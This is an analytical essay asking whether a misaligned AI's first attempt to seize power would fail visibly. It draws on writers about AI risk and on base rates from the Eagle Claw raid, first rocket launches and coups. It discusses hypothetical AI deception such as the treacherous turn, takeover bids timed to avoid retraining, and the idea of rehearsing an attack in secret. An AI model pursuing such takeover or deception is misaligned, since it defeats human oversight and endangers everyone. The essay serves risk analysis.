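# How often novel complex operations fail on the first attempt, and whether a misaligned AI would face the same odds

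## The argument that a misaligned AI's first bid for power would fail

A novel complex operation is an undertaking with many interdependent parts that nobody has carried out in the same combination before. Examples include a commando raid, an army's first battle in a new war, the first flight of a rocket, the first industrial plant to use a new process, and the launch of a national software system. Such operations have a reputation for going wrong the first time, and some writers on AI risk find this reassuring. They argue that an AI system's first attempt to take power from people would also be new and complicated, so it would probably fail and warn everyone while there was still time to act. Other writers think the comparison is misleading because the AI might be far more capable than any general or engineer. The disagreement matters for policy because a government can wait for a warning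 before restricting AI development only if it expects an obvious, survivable failure to come first.

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. An operation is *complex* if it has many steps or parts that depend on each other. It is *novel* if nobody has tried its full combination of steps, setting and opponent. Novelty comes in degrees, since a unit that has carried out fifty night raids still faces something new when the country, the building and the guards change. The *first attempt* is the first time anyone carries out the whole operation for real, whatever parts of it they tested before. A rocket's first launch is a first attempt even if its engines have run for hours on a test stand. *Rehearsal* means carrying out all or part of the operation under conditions designed to resemble the real ones. An AI has a *decisive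 strategic advantage* if it would succeed if it tried to take control from humanity, even if it never tries.

### Four outcomes that pass for failure

People use "failure" for at least four different outcomes, and an imaginary raid to free prisoners from a camp could end in any of them. The raid may collapse, with aircraft crashing and the force losing too many men to continue, so that nobody reaches the prisoners. The commander may call it off before the decisive step. The raiders may bring the prisoners out but lose several times as many men as they expected. Or they may do everything right and find the camp empty.

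An operation can fail in ways that its commander would regret but that would not protect people from an AI's bid for power. An AI that takes control two years late, after losing most of its hardware, has still taken control. Statistics on cost overruns and late openings are therefore weak evidence about whether a takeover would fail, even though project managers reasonably count those outcomes as failures. An AI that prepares a bid, judges the odds poor and stops may go unnoticed, and it can try again later. A failed first bid is grounds for hope only if it collapses visibly, or if the plan runs smoothly on a false belief, such as one about how people would react, and leaves enough people alive and in charge to respond.

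### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Novel complex operations often fail when someone first carries them out in full.
2. The main causes of those failures are ones that reasoning alone does not remove.
3. A misaligned AI's bid for power would be a novel complex operation, and the AI could not rehearse it without exposing itself.
4. People would notice the failure and respond in time.

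The conclusion is that the first bid would probably fail and would give warning.

Much of the material for this argument comes from Effective Altruism Forum posts by titotal, the pseudonym of a computational physicist. The posts don't lay out these four steps, but they give reasons for each. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024), named after a video-game player who charges in before his team is ready, argues that some AI systems will be foolish in some respects, as some very clever people are. It predicts that the most overconfident of them will attack first, and illustrates this with a simple simulation of AIs that misjudge how long they need to prepare. Waiting is risky for a plotting AI, because its developers may shut it down or a stronger rival with other goals may appear. The result would be a *warning shot*, a failed attack that alerts people to the danger. Some writers reserve that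 term for a global catastrophe, but titotal thinks a much smaller event would be enough.

*The bullseye framework*, in which titotal brings several such posts together, gives another reason to expect mistakes. Developers fix the flaws that hurt an AI's performance at its job, but have little reason to look for others. Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories, for example, didn't hurt his chess. An AI built to design factories might have equally wild misconceptions about politics or war, and nobody would find out until it acted on them.

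An earlier form of this dispute concerns what writers on AI risk call the "treacherous turn", the possibility that an AI behaves well while it is weak, to avoid being modified or shut down, and drops the pretence once it can resist. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, objected in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because a web of lies soon becomes hard to maintain. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the name "sordid stumble" for his alternative. Goertzel's objection is about deception and leaves open how a takeover would go, but it similarly suggests that trouble would show early.

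*Preparing for a warning shot* associates the older view that no warning would come especially with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, and gives a reason to doubt it. Developers now retrain and replace models frequently, so a model that expects to lose its present goals before it is strong enough to win might make a clumsy or partial attempt while it still can. This matters because the four premises don't cover whether an AI would try at all when its chances were poor. If it would not, there may be no failed first bid to observe.

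### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for judging Premise 1 is a complete list of first attempts in some field, including the successes. Famous disasters are a poor substitute, since people write books about them and forget the launches and landings that went to plan. The word "often" also needs a number. If one first attempt in five fails, the premise is true in the ordinary sense of "often", but it gives no reason to think that any particular attempt would *probably* fail. The estimate also depends on which past cases are counted. This set of cases is called a *reference class*, and the share of them that failed is the *base rate*. Rockets and raids may have quite different base rates, and it is far from obvious which of them a bid for world power resembles.

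The claim about causes is harder to test. titotal defends a version of it in *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons*, granting that an AI with internet access could look up every law of physics that matters for practical purposes, but arguing that it would still be unable to work out many of the consequences. titotal's example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, which determines the colour of an LED and is fundamental to how a transistor works. In principle, one equation gives the answer. But every electron interacts with every other, so describing N electrons on a grid with K points in each direction takes about K^(3N) terms. For salt, with 28 electrons and ten points in each direction, that is 10^84 terms, more than the number of atoms in the universe, just to write down the state.

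Physicists approximate instead, and more accurate methods take much more computing time. A quick method commonly gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more, and one of the most accurate methods in practical use still misses by 8% for diamond. By titotal's simplified figures, a supercomputer that takes one minute to run the quick method on 100 electrons would take about 19,000 years to run the accurate one on 10,000.

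Some questions can't be answered with any amount of computing power, because the planner lacks a necessary fact. titotal imagines an AI that has chatted with an employee for a week and must guess the employee's password on the first try. A note reveals that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. But someone the AI barely knows chose that name twenty years ago, and the chat contains essentially no information about it, so the AI would have to find the name elsewhere.

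titotal applies this to a scenario of Yudkowsky's, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory, persuades someone to mix the resulting proteins, obtains a microscopic factory and uses it to build a weapon that kills everyone at once. The AI would have to predict the laboratory staff, the proteins, the factory's products, the weapon, and conditions across the whole planet and in every human body. titotal puts the chance that at least one of these steps defeats practical computation above 99%, where a step counts as computable only if it works within the first few tries and with almost no experiments. The figure is a guess, and titotal calls it one. It also applies to that plan alone: titotal doubts that a real AI would choose it and recommends a similar analysis of likelier plans, such as an engineered virus.

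Two kinds of evidence would help test this premise. The first is inquiries into past failures, which can show whether the planners lacked a fact they could not have deduced, had bad luck, or ignored information they already had. A better reasoner would avoid many failures of the last kind, so the premise is weaker if most failures are of that kind. The second is how often experiments still overturn the best predictions in fields where people have already applied a great deal of intelligence and data.

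If an AI cannot close the gaps by thinking, it has to experiment, which takes time, can go wrong and can give the plan away. A secret laboratory needs premises, staff and a cover story, and any of the staff may grow suspicious. A weapons trial may kill people, and others will ask why. A rocket company can blow up prototypes in public and improve the next one, but a conspirator cannot. Premise 3 therefore depends on how much the operations that worked first time owed to rehearsal, and how much of that rehearsal the planners could have done in secret, in simulation or in pieces. One reader of *The bullseye framework* objected that developers may train an AI in many of the abilities a takeover needs, including strategic planning and the control of physical systems. Measurements of how AI agents perform on unfamiliar tasks are directly relevant here. The premise also assumes that the bid is a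 single operation. An AI that gained influence through many small steps, each harmless on its own, could learn from each one.

Premise 4, which combines the claims that people would notice and that they would act in time, is the most openly disputed. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They think an AI able to defeat humanity would not make clumsy mistakes. They allow that a weaker AI might cause a disaster, but they doubt that people would draw the right lesson from it. If a terrorist used an AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. They point out that after Covid-19, research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely without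 restriction.

Yudkowsky and Soares also question whether a warning would be of much technical use. After a fire killed the Apollo 1 crew, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause because they understood every component of the spacecraft. Nobody can do the same for a modern AI, because its developers train it without designing its inner workings.

titotal expects a far stronger reaction and cites the decades of airport security that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the check that Chernobyl put on nuclear power. Examples can be found for either side, so a fair test would look at a range of accidents and near misses and ask what separated those that changed policy from those that did not. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* proposes some candidates. One is whether a workable policy already exists, with advocates in a position to push it. Another is whether people read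 the event as a reason for less AI or for more.

Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that the book leaves unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

### Humanity's "first critical try"

Yudkowsky and others make what looks like the reverse of the argument so far, with people rather than the AI facing the untried operation. They hold that people must align a sufficiently powerful AI, or make it pursue the goals that people intend, on the "first critical try". *Contra Collier on IABIED* summarizes the idea as having only one chance to specify an AI's values correctly, because a first failure would be catastrophic.

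The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that, in a loose sense, critical tries are everywhere. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is betting their life that it isn't poisoned, and would learn nothing from being wrong, but the risk is tiny. A single try is frightening only when failure is reasonably likely. Carlsmith adds that people can still learn from failures short of the worst, for instance by catching an AI in an attempted takeover. They have also sometimes got complex technical things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by first working on lower-stakes problems that were close enough to the real one. He sees the core of the worry as the possibility that AI offers no lower-stakes problem that is close enough. Premise 3 raises the same doubt about whether the AI could adequately rehearse a bid for power.

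Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the first point at which an AI holds a decisive strategic advantage. From then on, people could no longer stop the AI, so their safety depends on what it chooses to do. An AI whose bid for power fails did not have that advantage when it made the bid, so its defeat was not humanity's critical try, which may still lie ahead. A misaligned AI's first bid could easily fail, then, and humanity could still face a critical try later. For example, an early system might make a bad attempt and lose, developers might carry on, and a later system with the wrong goals and a decisive advantage might win. In practice, the line between having a decisive advantage and lacking one is blurred. Carlsmith notes that any given attempt succeeds with some probability, and that developers may build a succession of systems, each with better odds than the last.

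He also distinguishes between cases in which one AI holds an advantage alone, cases in which several AIs hold one if they coordinate, and cases in which many AIs grab power at around the same time without a common plan. The four premises fit the first two best. In the third, there is no single operation that could fail, so a record of failed raids and rocket launches is less informative.

Aligning an AI more capable than its makers would also be a novel complex operation. If such operations usually fail on the first attempt for reasons that intelligence cannot remove, that is evidence that the first attempt at alignment would fail, as well as the AI's first bid for power. The two sides may get different numbers of tries. People need every AI that could take over to leave them in control, but a failed bid by one AI does not prevent another from trying, possibly after reading a published account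 of what went wrong.

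## Many steps and little margin: Operation Eagle Claw

A plan can be likely to fail even though each of its steps is likely to work. If every step has to succeed, the plan's chance of success is the product of each step's chance of working once the earlier steps have worked. If the steps are also independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of another, each step's chance is the same as if it were taken alone. Twenty independent steps with a 95% chance each give the plan a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of success. At 99% a step, the plan's chance is about 82%. An even chance over twenty steps requires about 97% on each.

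This product rule is easy to misuse. Anyone can divide a plan into more steps, but each smaller step should then be given a higher chance of success. Most real plans also have some *margin*, meaning spare equipment, time or alternatives that let the operation survive the failure of a part. A raid that needs six helicopters and sends eight can lose any two and still have enough.

A failed step also does less harm if someone notices and can try again. If each of the twenty steps had a 95% chance of success and allowed one independent second try, each would work 99.75% of the time and the whole plan would succeed about 95% of the time. In practice, a second try takes time and may fail for the same reason as the first.

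A *common-cause failure* occurs when one event disables several parts at once. Shared causes can help a plan that has no spares. If all twenty steps need only fine weather, and fine weather has a 95% chance, then the plan also has a 95% chance, compared with 36% if each step had a separate 95% chance. But shared causes reduce margin, because one event can disable the backups too, as when a flood hits a basement that holds two backup generators.

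### Two nights to Tehran

On 4 November 1979 a group of Iranians seized the US Embassy in Tehran and took the Americans there hostage. American officers began planning a rescue within days. The attempt, Operation Eagle Claw, began on the evening of 24 April 1980 and ended before dawn with eight Americans dead and no hostages freed. The main official study of what went wrong is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), the public version of a classified review by six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway. None of the six had taken part in the planning.

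The rescue was to take two nights. On the first, RH-53D helicopters would leave the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* and fly nearly 600 nautical miles, low and in darkness, to a desert site the planners called Desert One. C-130 transport aircraft would bring the rescue team and the fuel by a different route. According to Carter's report to Congress, the team numbered about 90 and Desert One was about 200 miles from Tehran. The helicopters would refuel at Desert One, pick up the team and carry it to a hideout nearer the city before daylight.

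According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's account of the plan, the helicopters and troops would then hide through the day. On the second night, CIA agents already in Iran would bring trucks and drive into Tehran with the assault force, while other troops cut the electricity to the area. Gunships would circle overhead in case the force needed supporting fire. Army Rangers would capture Manzariyeh Air Base, near the city, so that large transport aircraft could land there.

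In mid-January the planners set the number of helicopters at eight aboard the carrier, seven at launch, six at the refuelling site and five at the hideout. The task force commander, Major General James Vaught, later concluded that the mission could not continue from the refuelling site, Desert One, with fewer than six. The helicopters needed eight hours of darkness, plus one in reserve, and by 1 May the night would last only nine hours and 16 minutes. By 10 May the heat would reduce the load each helicopter could lift. The Holloway group concluded that the plan left "little margin to compensate for mistakes or plain bad luck".

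### The night of 24 April

All eight helicopters took off. About two hours later, the crew of Helicopter 6 saw a warning of possible rotor-blade failure. The spar inside each blade holds pressurized nitrogen, and a loss of pressure can mean a crack. The crew landed, confirmed the reading on the blade and abandoned the aircraft, as normal procedures required. Another helicopter picked them up and flew on.

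About an hour after that, the formation flew into a cloud of suspended dust, came out, and then entered a second, denser one. The pilots, navigating by sight with night-vision goggles, lost contact with one another. The leader and one other pilot turned out of the first cloud and landed. The leader called Vaught on a radio that the other crews could not hear, and Vaught told him to continue. In the second cloud, Helicopter 5 lost several critical flight and navigation instruments, and its pilot turned back to the *Nimitz* when he was about 25 minutes from clear air and 55 minutes from Desert One.

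The remaining six landed between 50 and 85 minutes late. One of them, Helicopter 2, had a partial hydraulic failure on the way, and its crew had kept going, hoping to repair it. They had no replacement pump, and even with one they could not have finished the repair before daylight. That left five usable helicopters. Vaught told Washington that he intended to call off the mission, and President Jimmy Carter agreed.

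During the withdrawal, one helicopter moved aside so another could refuel for the flight home, and struck a C-130 full of men waiting to leave. The resulting fire killed eight crew members and injured five other people. The survivors crowded into the remaining C-130s and left the helicopters behind.

The people in charge knew little about what was happening at the time. *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume XI, Part 1, Iran* (State Department, Office of the Historian, 2020) includes transcripts, in *265. Editorial Note*, of calls between Carter and General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Jones first reported burns and injuries, and only later some deaths. He also believed that one helicopter crew was missing in southern Iran, and he and Carter discussed how to get it out. By the Holloway group's count, no crew was missing, since seven crews had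 reached Desert One in six helicopters and the eighth was back on the *Nimitz*.

The Iranians knew even less. At Desert One, beside a road, the Americans had stopped a bus with 44 people aboard and set fire to a fuel truck, whose driver had escaped in a pickup. Yet as the last aircraft headed for the coast, Jones told Carter he had no report that anyone had raised the alarm. He expected the Iranians to take some hours to find the abandoned helicopters and identify them as American. The targets of a surprise operation may be slow to notice that it has failed, although a failure this violent would not have stayed hidden for long.

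### What two spare helicopters were worth

A simple sum shows how much depended on the reliability of each helicopter. Suppose each one independently has a 90% chance of reaching Desert One in working order. The chance that at least six of eight do so is the chance of exactly six, plus that of exactly seven, plus that of all eight:

28 × 0.9^6 × 0.1^2 + 8 × 0.9^7 × 0.1 + 0.9^8 = 0.149 + 0.383 + 0.430 = 0.962

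The 28 is the number of ways to choose which six of the eight helicopters arrive. With two spares, the mission gets past Desert One 96% of the time if each helicopter has a 90% chance of arriving, but only 68% of the time if each has a 75% chance. A planner who overestimated each helicopter's chance by 15 points would therefore put the risk of cancellation at one in 26 when it was about one in three. Sending ten helicopters at 75% would raise the chance of getting six to 92%.

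These percentages are illustrations, and one flight in which five of eight helicopters arrived fit to continue is too few to establish the true rate. The planners did assess reliability, using 18 months of records for all the RH-53Ds in service, and their analysis seemed to support sending eight. But the first plans had called for only about 80 people and four helicopters, and the number of helicopters rose to six, seven and then eight as the rescue force grew and the weather warmed. The Holloway group thought eight would have been ample for the original force, but each addition to the force used up some of the margin that the extra helicopters were supposed to provide.

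According to the Office of the Historian's *261. Editorial Note*, Carter and his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, agreed at a briefing on 16 April to increase the number of helicopters from seven to eight, but no more, because a larger fleet might give the operation away. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewers estimated that a planner without such constraints would have asked for at least ten, most likely 11, and up to 12 based on peacetime figures. The *Nimitz* had room for a few more, and the force could have refuelled ten at Desert One if it had accepted a smaller fuel reserve. The reviewers acknowledged that they had the benefit of hindsight and that extra helicopters would not have guaranteed success.

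### The dust cloud

The calculation above assumes that each helicopter's chance of failing was independent of the others'. That is wrong because all the helicopters still flying met the same dust clouds, with the same limited navigation equipment and under the same rule of radio silence.

Suppose half of all nights are clear, when each helicopter has a 90% chance of success, and half are dusty, when each has a 60% chance. The average is still 75%, but the helicopters now tend to succeed or fail together.

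| Helicopters sent | At least six arrive, each independently at 75% | At least six arrive, half the nights dusty |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18% | 29% |
| 8 | 68% | 64% |
| 10 | 92% | 82% |

The shared weather improves the odds when there are no spares, because on a clear night all six helicopters have a good chance of getting through together. With ten helicopters, it more than doubles the risk of falling short of six, from 8% to 18%. In the extreme case where dust stopped every helicopter one night in ten, no number of spares could raise the odds of success above 90%.

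The dust did not cause all three losses. Helicopter 6 landed before the first dust cloud, and Helicopter 2 had a leak from a cracked nut. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewers judged that a sixth working helicopter would have been available if there had been no dust, or if one more aircraft had stayed serviceable despite it. Spares could have made up for the loss of Helicopter 5 but not for the delay, because ten helicopters arriving 85 minutes late would still have used up an hour's reserve of darkness. According to the review, the lateness alone might have been reason enough to abort, and continuing that late with six working helicopters might have ended worse.

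### Information that did not reach the pilots

The dust surprised the pilots, even though the task force's own weather team had identified suspended dust as a hazard in Iran. A table in the weather annex to the plan showed how often it occurred, by place and month. The information came from a 1970 intelligence survey and had been available to the task force since December. To protect secrecy, the planners kept the forecasters away from the aircrews, and an intelligence officer carried weather information to the training sites. The helicopter pilots said nobody had told them about the dust, and the C-130 pilots did not know of it either.

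The forecast for the night did not predict poor visibility over long stretches of the route. A C-130 sent ahead could have found the dust, but the planners feared that another flight would attract attention. They also trusted the forecasts and saw no need for C-130s to guide the helicopters. The reviewers thought guide planes would most likely have got Helicopter 5 to Desert One. They thought face-to-face meetings between the forecasters and the pilots might not have brought up the dust and probably would not have changed the result.

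The three lost helicopters are mixed evidence for the claim that reasoning cannot remove the main causes of failure. The pilot of Helicopter 5 said afterwards that he would probably have continued if he had known that the dust ended ahead and that Desert One was clear. The crew of the leading C-130 knew both facts, but nobody told him.

Helicopter 6 is a less obvious case. The reviewers found that no RH-53D had developed a cracked blade spar in more than 38,000 flying hours. The Navy's repair depot had inspected 43 blades sent in after the same kind of warning, and all were sound. A 1974 study by the manufacturer, Sikorsky, estimated that even a cracked spar would last about 27 hours at 120 knots, and the Air Force allowed up to five more hours of flight at moderate speed after a warning. The crew needed roughly three hours to reach Desert One. Continuing would still have been risky, because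 the five-hour limit might not have covered the flying that remained after Desert One. But a warning like this had occurred in training, and nobody had researched it for the crews. Only the hydraulic leak looks like plain bad luck, and the mission was one helicopter short.

The force might well have got past Desert One if it had been given facts that somebody on its own side already had. But the planners had reasons for withholding them. The rescuers had to reach the embassy before the guards could harm or move the hostages, so a leak at any point would have ended the mission. The Holloway group called the balance between secrecy and preparation its most difficult judgment. It concluded that a more precise security plan would have allowed most of its suggested changes without greater risk of discovery. That is plausible, but the secrecy did hold until the aircraft had left Iran, and nobody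 can say whether it would have held under looser rules.

### The rehearsal that did not happen

Secrecy also stopped the whole force from practising the full plan together. Parts of the force had trained on every segment, but at separate places, and some crews gave their criticisms by telephone or teletype rather than in person. The last test for Desert One, on 13–14 April, used two C-130s and four helicopters. On the night of the mission, the men had to work in dust and darkness among more aircraft than they had ever practised with, and the noise of 28 engines made voices and radios hard to hear.

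The on-scene commander had no recognizable command post, and he and his staff wore nothing to identify them. Some helicopter pilots did not know who was giving them orders and questioned the instruction to leave their aircraft. When the collision happened, the commander was away from his radio. His operator sent an incomplete message without a call sign, and several bases then blocked the frequency by calling to ask what had happened.

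The Joint Chiefs of Staff review concluded that a full rehearsal would probably have exposed these weaknesses. It also judged that better command arrangements at Desert One would not have changed the outcome, because the helicopters were already lost. The lack of a full rehearsal therefore probably does not explain the abort, though it may explain the confusion that followed.

The reviewers also gave a broader explanation, that the United States had no standing force for this kind of mission, so the Joint Chiefs had to find a commander, a staff, a plan and the units from scratch. They recommended a permanent counterterrorist task force. They said no single action had caused the failure, and that they had found "not a shred of evidence of culpable neglect or incompetence".

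William Odom, who read the full classified report, was much harsher. In *353. Memorandum From William Odom of the National Security Council Staff*, he told Brzezinski that the report's writers had hedged to keep blame out of the open, and that the evidence would justify forced resignations at a very high level. He thought the failure to send C-130s as guides was inexcusable, because American raiders had used them in Vietnam in 1970. He also pointed out that the Marine colonel who believed he was in charge of the helicopters had never been appointed to that role. Odom admitted that he had encouraged confidence in the plan himself after seeing too little of the rehearsals. If he was right, much of what went wrong was ordinary bad organization, which a more competent planner could have avoided.

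### The stages nobody reached

The abort on 24 April came before any of the steps that seem hardest: hiding the helicopters near Tehran for a day, driving a force into the city, storming the embassy and capturing the air base. Suppose the plan had a 68% chance of getting past Desert One. If the remaining stages together had a 90% chance of success, the whole plan had a 61% chance; if they had a 20% chance, it had about a 14% chance. The abort at Desert One was equally likely in either case.

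The Joint Chiefs of Staff review called the unexecuted part of the plan sound and the overall probability of success good. It also said that the odds of that part were virtually impossible to measure, since armed Iranians would by then have been reacting to the rescuers. The second judgment is easier to defend, because even with six working helicopters, the force would have departed Desert One behind schedule, left a burnt-out truck and an empty bus beside a well-travelled road, and then had to hide for a whole day.

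## Choosing what to count: first rocket flights and coups

A forecaster needs the base rate of failure in a reference class of similar cases, because a single raid cannot show how often such raids fail. Project planners can use such rates to correct their own optimism. But every new case belongs to many reference classes, whose base rates can differ by a factor of five or more.

Rockets are a good example because launches are public and usually succeed or fail within the hour. *Satellite statistics*, a running tally on Jonathan's Space Pages, lists 7,012 attempts to reach orbit, of which 395 (5.6%) failed. The failure rate has been lower in recent years, with eight failures in 276 attempts in 2026 by late November. But most of those launches used rockets that had flown many times before.

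### What counts as a new rocket

On 15 November 2026 a Vulcan rocket failed about ten minutes after leaving Florida, destroying 40 Amazon internet satellites. According to Mediasat's *Amazon Loses 40 Amazon Leo Satellites in Vulcan Centaur Rocket Failure* (2026), this was Vulcan's fifth flight and the first total mission failure in the 20-year history of its maker, United Launch Alliance. It was also the first Vulcan to fly with six strap-on boosters. Counting by the rocket's name gives a successful first flight in January 2024 and a failure on the fifth, while treating each arrangement of boosters as a new vehicle gives a failed first flight. The second count may mislead here, since all six boosters worked normally and the trouble came while the upper stage was firing. The company had not yet named a cause.

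Cross and Vesely, two NASA risk analysts, use the broader definition in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (2018). They count a vehicle as new if its design is completely new or significantly changes an existing one, for example with a new engine, a different upper stage or different boosters. They examined the first two flights of each new American vehicle since 1980 whose developer already had at least five successful launches. Of these 151 flights, 15 failed, or about one in ten. With so few failures, the true average is uncertain, and they estimate that it lies between one in 16 and one in seven.

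A stricter definition of a new rocket gives a much higher failure rate. *First flight facts*, in The Space Review, counts a vehicle as new only if it does not derive directly from an existing one. By that standard, 29 new rockets flew worldwide between January 1980 and March 2002, and 14 failed on their first flight. Experienced companies failed 33% of the time and novices 73%, which fits six failures in 18 flights and eight in 11. Second flights were hardly safer, with failure rates of 38% for experienced companies and 57% for novices.

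Two tables of first flights come from Seradata, a commercial launch database. Seradata's *Maiden flights are becoming more reliable* (2013) lists 22 "brand new" rockets since 1990, of which 11 failed on their first flight. Only three of the ten that first flew from 2000 onwards failed. The improvement did not last, as Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*, written after a German rocket crashed in March 2025, counts 18 failures in 40 first flights since 2010.

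| Count | What it treats as new | Flights | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross and Vesely | New or significantly modified US vehicles, experienced developers, first two flights, 1980–2017 | 151 | 10% |
| The Space Review | Vehicles not directly derived from another, worldwide, first flights, 1980–2002 | 29 | 48% |
| Seradata | "Brand new" vehicles, first flights, 1990–2013 | 22 | 50% |
| Slingshot | New vehicles, first flights, 2010 to March 2025 | 40 | 45% |

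The counts are compatible. Leaving out the novices lowers The Space Review's figure from 48% to 33%, and most of the remaining gap probably comes from modified rockets. Cross and Vesely's list includes nine versions of the Atlas V and nine of the Delta IV, each of which could contribute two flights. The Delta IV has a single row in Seradata's 2013 table, but three versions of the Ariane 5 have separate rows, so that table also includes some modified designs. The Space Review describes newness as a spectrum. Developers have historically failed about one time in ten when they changed part of a proven rocket and closer to one time in two when they started from scratch.

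First flights since then have been similarly mixed. In 2025 the American New Glenn and the Chinese Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A all reached orbit on their first flights, but each lost its booster while trying to land it for reuse, as *12 times rockets and spacecraft crashed and burned in 2025* (2025) recounts. Most people would still call these flights successes, because landing was a secondary aim. Novice rocket builders did worse. Germany's Spectrum fell into the sea after about half a minute of powered flight, though it reached orbit on its second attempt, in September 2026. The Hanbit-Nano, built by the startup Innospace, came down about a minute after liftoff in December 2025, according to *South Korean startup Innospace fails on its 1st orbital launch attempt* (2025).

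NASA faced the same choice of reference class in March 2026, shortly before Artemis II, the second flight of its Space Launch System and the first with a crew. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, told Scientific American that for new rockets "one out of two is successful", although he thought NASA was in a much better position. According to *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*, he also suggested a failure rate of about 2% for the second or third launch of a crewed programme that flies regularly, but Artemis had last flown in 2022. Slingshot's table gives a 27% failure rate for second flights of all new rockets, while Cross and Vesely would start from about 7% for a rocket with one successful flight. Artemis II flew successfully in April, but a single success is weak evidence about which of these numbers was right.

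### NASA's arithmetic for a first flight

Cross and Vesely's 7% comes from a method for estimating the risk of a rocket that has never flown. They sorted their 15 failures by the part that failed, then divided each count by the number of such parts that had flown. They then imagined a new two-stage rocket with three main engines, two solid-fuel boosters and two upper-stage engines. Each engine and booster needs its own steering mechanism, so the rocket has seven of them.

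| Part | Failures / number flown | Chance that one fails | Number on the rocket | Chance that any fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight electronics and software | 2 / 151 | 1.3% | 1 | 1.3% |
| First-stage engine | 2 / 203 | 1.0% | 3 | 2.9% |
| Solid-fuel booster | 1 / 161 | 0.6% | 2 | 1.2% |
| Upper-stage engine | 3 / 148 | 2.0% | 2 | 4.0% |
| Separation of the stages | 3 / 220 | 1.4% | 1 | 1.4% |
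| Release of the nose cone | 3 / 149 | 2.0% | 1 | 2.0% |
| Steering mechanism | 1 / 512 | 0.2% | 7 | 1.4% |

The last column adds up to about 14.2%, but simple addition counts a flight twice if two parts fail on it. The published total is slightly lower because it follows from the product rule:

1 − (0.987 × 0.971 × 0.988 × 0.960 × 0.986 × 0.980 × 0.986) = 0.134

The hypothetical rocket has a 13.4% chance of failing on its first flight, which is higher than the one-in-ten average because it has more engines than the average rocket. The calculation treats failures as independent, and each line of the table is based on three or fewer failures, so the third digit means little.

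The estimate then falls with each successful flight, from about one in seven at the start to one in 14 (7.0%) after one, one in 21 after two, one in 28 after three and one in 75 (1.3%) after ten. In effect, the starting estimate has about as much weight as a single flight, so one success nearly halves it.

In Slingshot's table, two of the 13 rockets that succeeded on their first flight and flew again failed on the second, compared with five of the 13 that failed on their first flight and flew again. This is a rough check on a very small sample, but it supports the idea that a rocket is more likely to succeed on its second flight if it succeeded on its first. This is partly because engineers use each flight to find and fix faults, and partly because a success is evidence that the rocket had few serious faults to begin with, but neither benefit is available before the first attempt.

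Developers can get some of the benefit before the first flight by using parts that have flown on other rockets. In one worked example, Cross and Vesely credit the boosters, the upper-stage engines and part of the steering with five flights' worth of experience each, which lowers the risk of the first flight from 13.4% to about 9%. The main engines, separation systems and software are new, so they get no credit. A developer who found and corrected every hidden defect before launch would start at 1.3%, as if the rocket had already flown ten times, but how close a real programme comes to that is a matter of judgement.

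Engineers' own risk models usually make early flights look safer. The standard method, *probabilistic risk assessment*, lists the ways a system can fail and combines their probabilities. Cross and Vesely explain that these models typically describe a mature rocket, after tests and flights have exposed many of its original faults. The models omit or underestimate design errors, poor quality control, faulty installation and environmental effects. They also miss failures that share a cause, because developers can do only limited testing of the whole system before flight. An average rocket's first flight can be ten times as risky as a flight once it is mature.

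To correct for this, they propose a weighted average, p = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × pₑ, where p₀ is the risk for the mature rocket and pₑ the risk for an untried one. The weight f is 1 if the developer has earned no credit for experience or preparation, and 0 if the rocket can be treated as mature. With p₀ = 1.3% and pₑ = 13.4%, a weight of one half gives a risk of about 7%.

A cleverer engineer might make fewer design errors. But Cross and Vesely warn that new technology may fail in ways nobody has yet seen, and we can't estimate the probability of those failures from a list of past ones.

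### Coups

No opponent tries to stop a rocket, so coups are a closer comparison for attempts to take power, and the closest with a large body of records. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count an event as a coup attempt if soldiers or other members of the state elite openly and illegally try to remove the head of the government. The attempt succeeds if they seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters of 1991 therefore failed, since they deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. Powell and Thyne admit that a week is somewhat arbitrary. They considered defining success as installing a government of the plotters' choice, but that would have required knowing what the plotters really wanted.

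Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Later updates have barely changed the success rate. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a working paper that uses their definition, counts 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* cites 245 successes up to 2024 from the same dataset. Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger to their data page on 29 August 2026 and warned that substantial revisions would follow.

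Secondhand coup figures can be misleading. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) reports that the dataset contains "112 coup attempts and 111 successful coups" in Africa since 1950, but the 112 must be the failed attempts, because Powell and Thyne had already counted 169 African attempts by 2010. The African success rate is therefore also about half.

Coup success rates have varied widely around the average. Between 2003 and 2010, 12 of 18 attempts worldwide succeeded. Using a different dataset, the Pew Research Center reported in 2017 that only a quarter of that decade's 24 attempts had succeeded, compared with well over half between 1946 and 1969. Index on Censorship, citing figures from Powell and Thyne, reports that eight of the 13 attempts in Africa from 2021 to 2023 succeeded.

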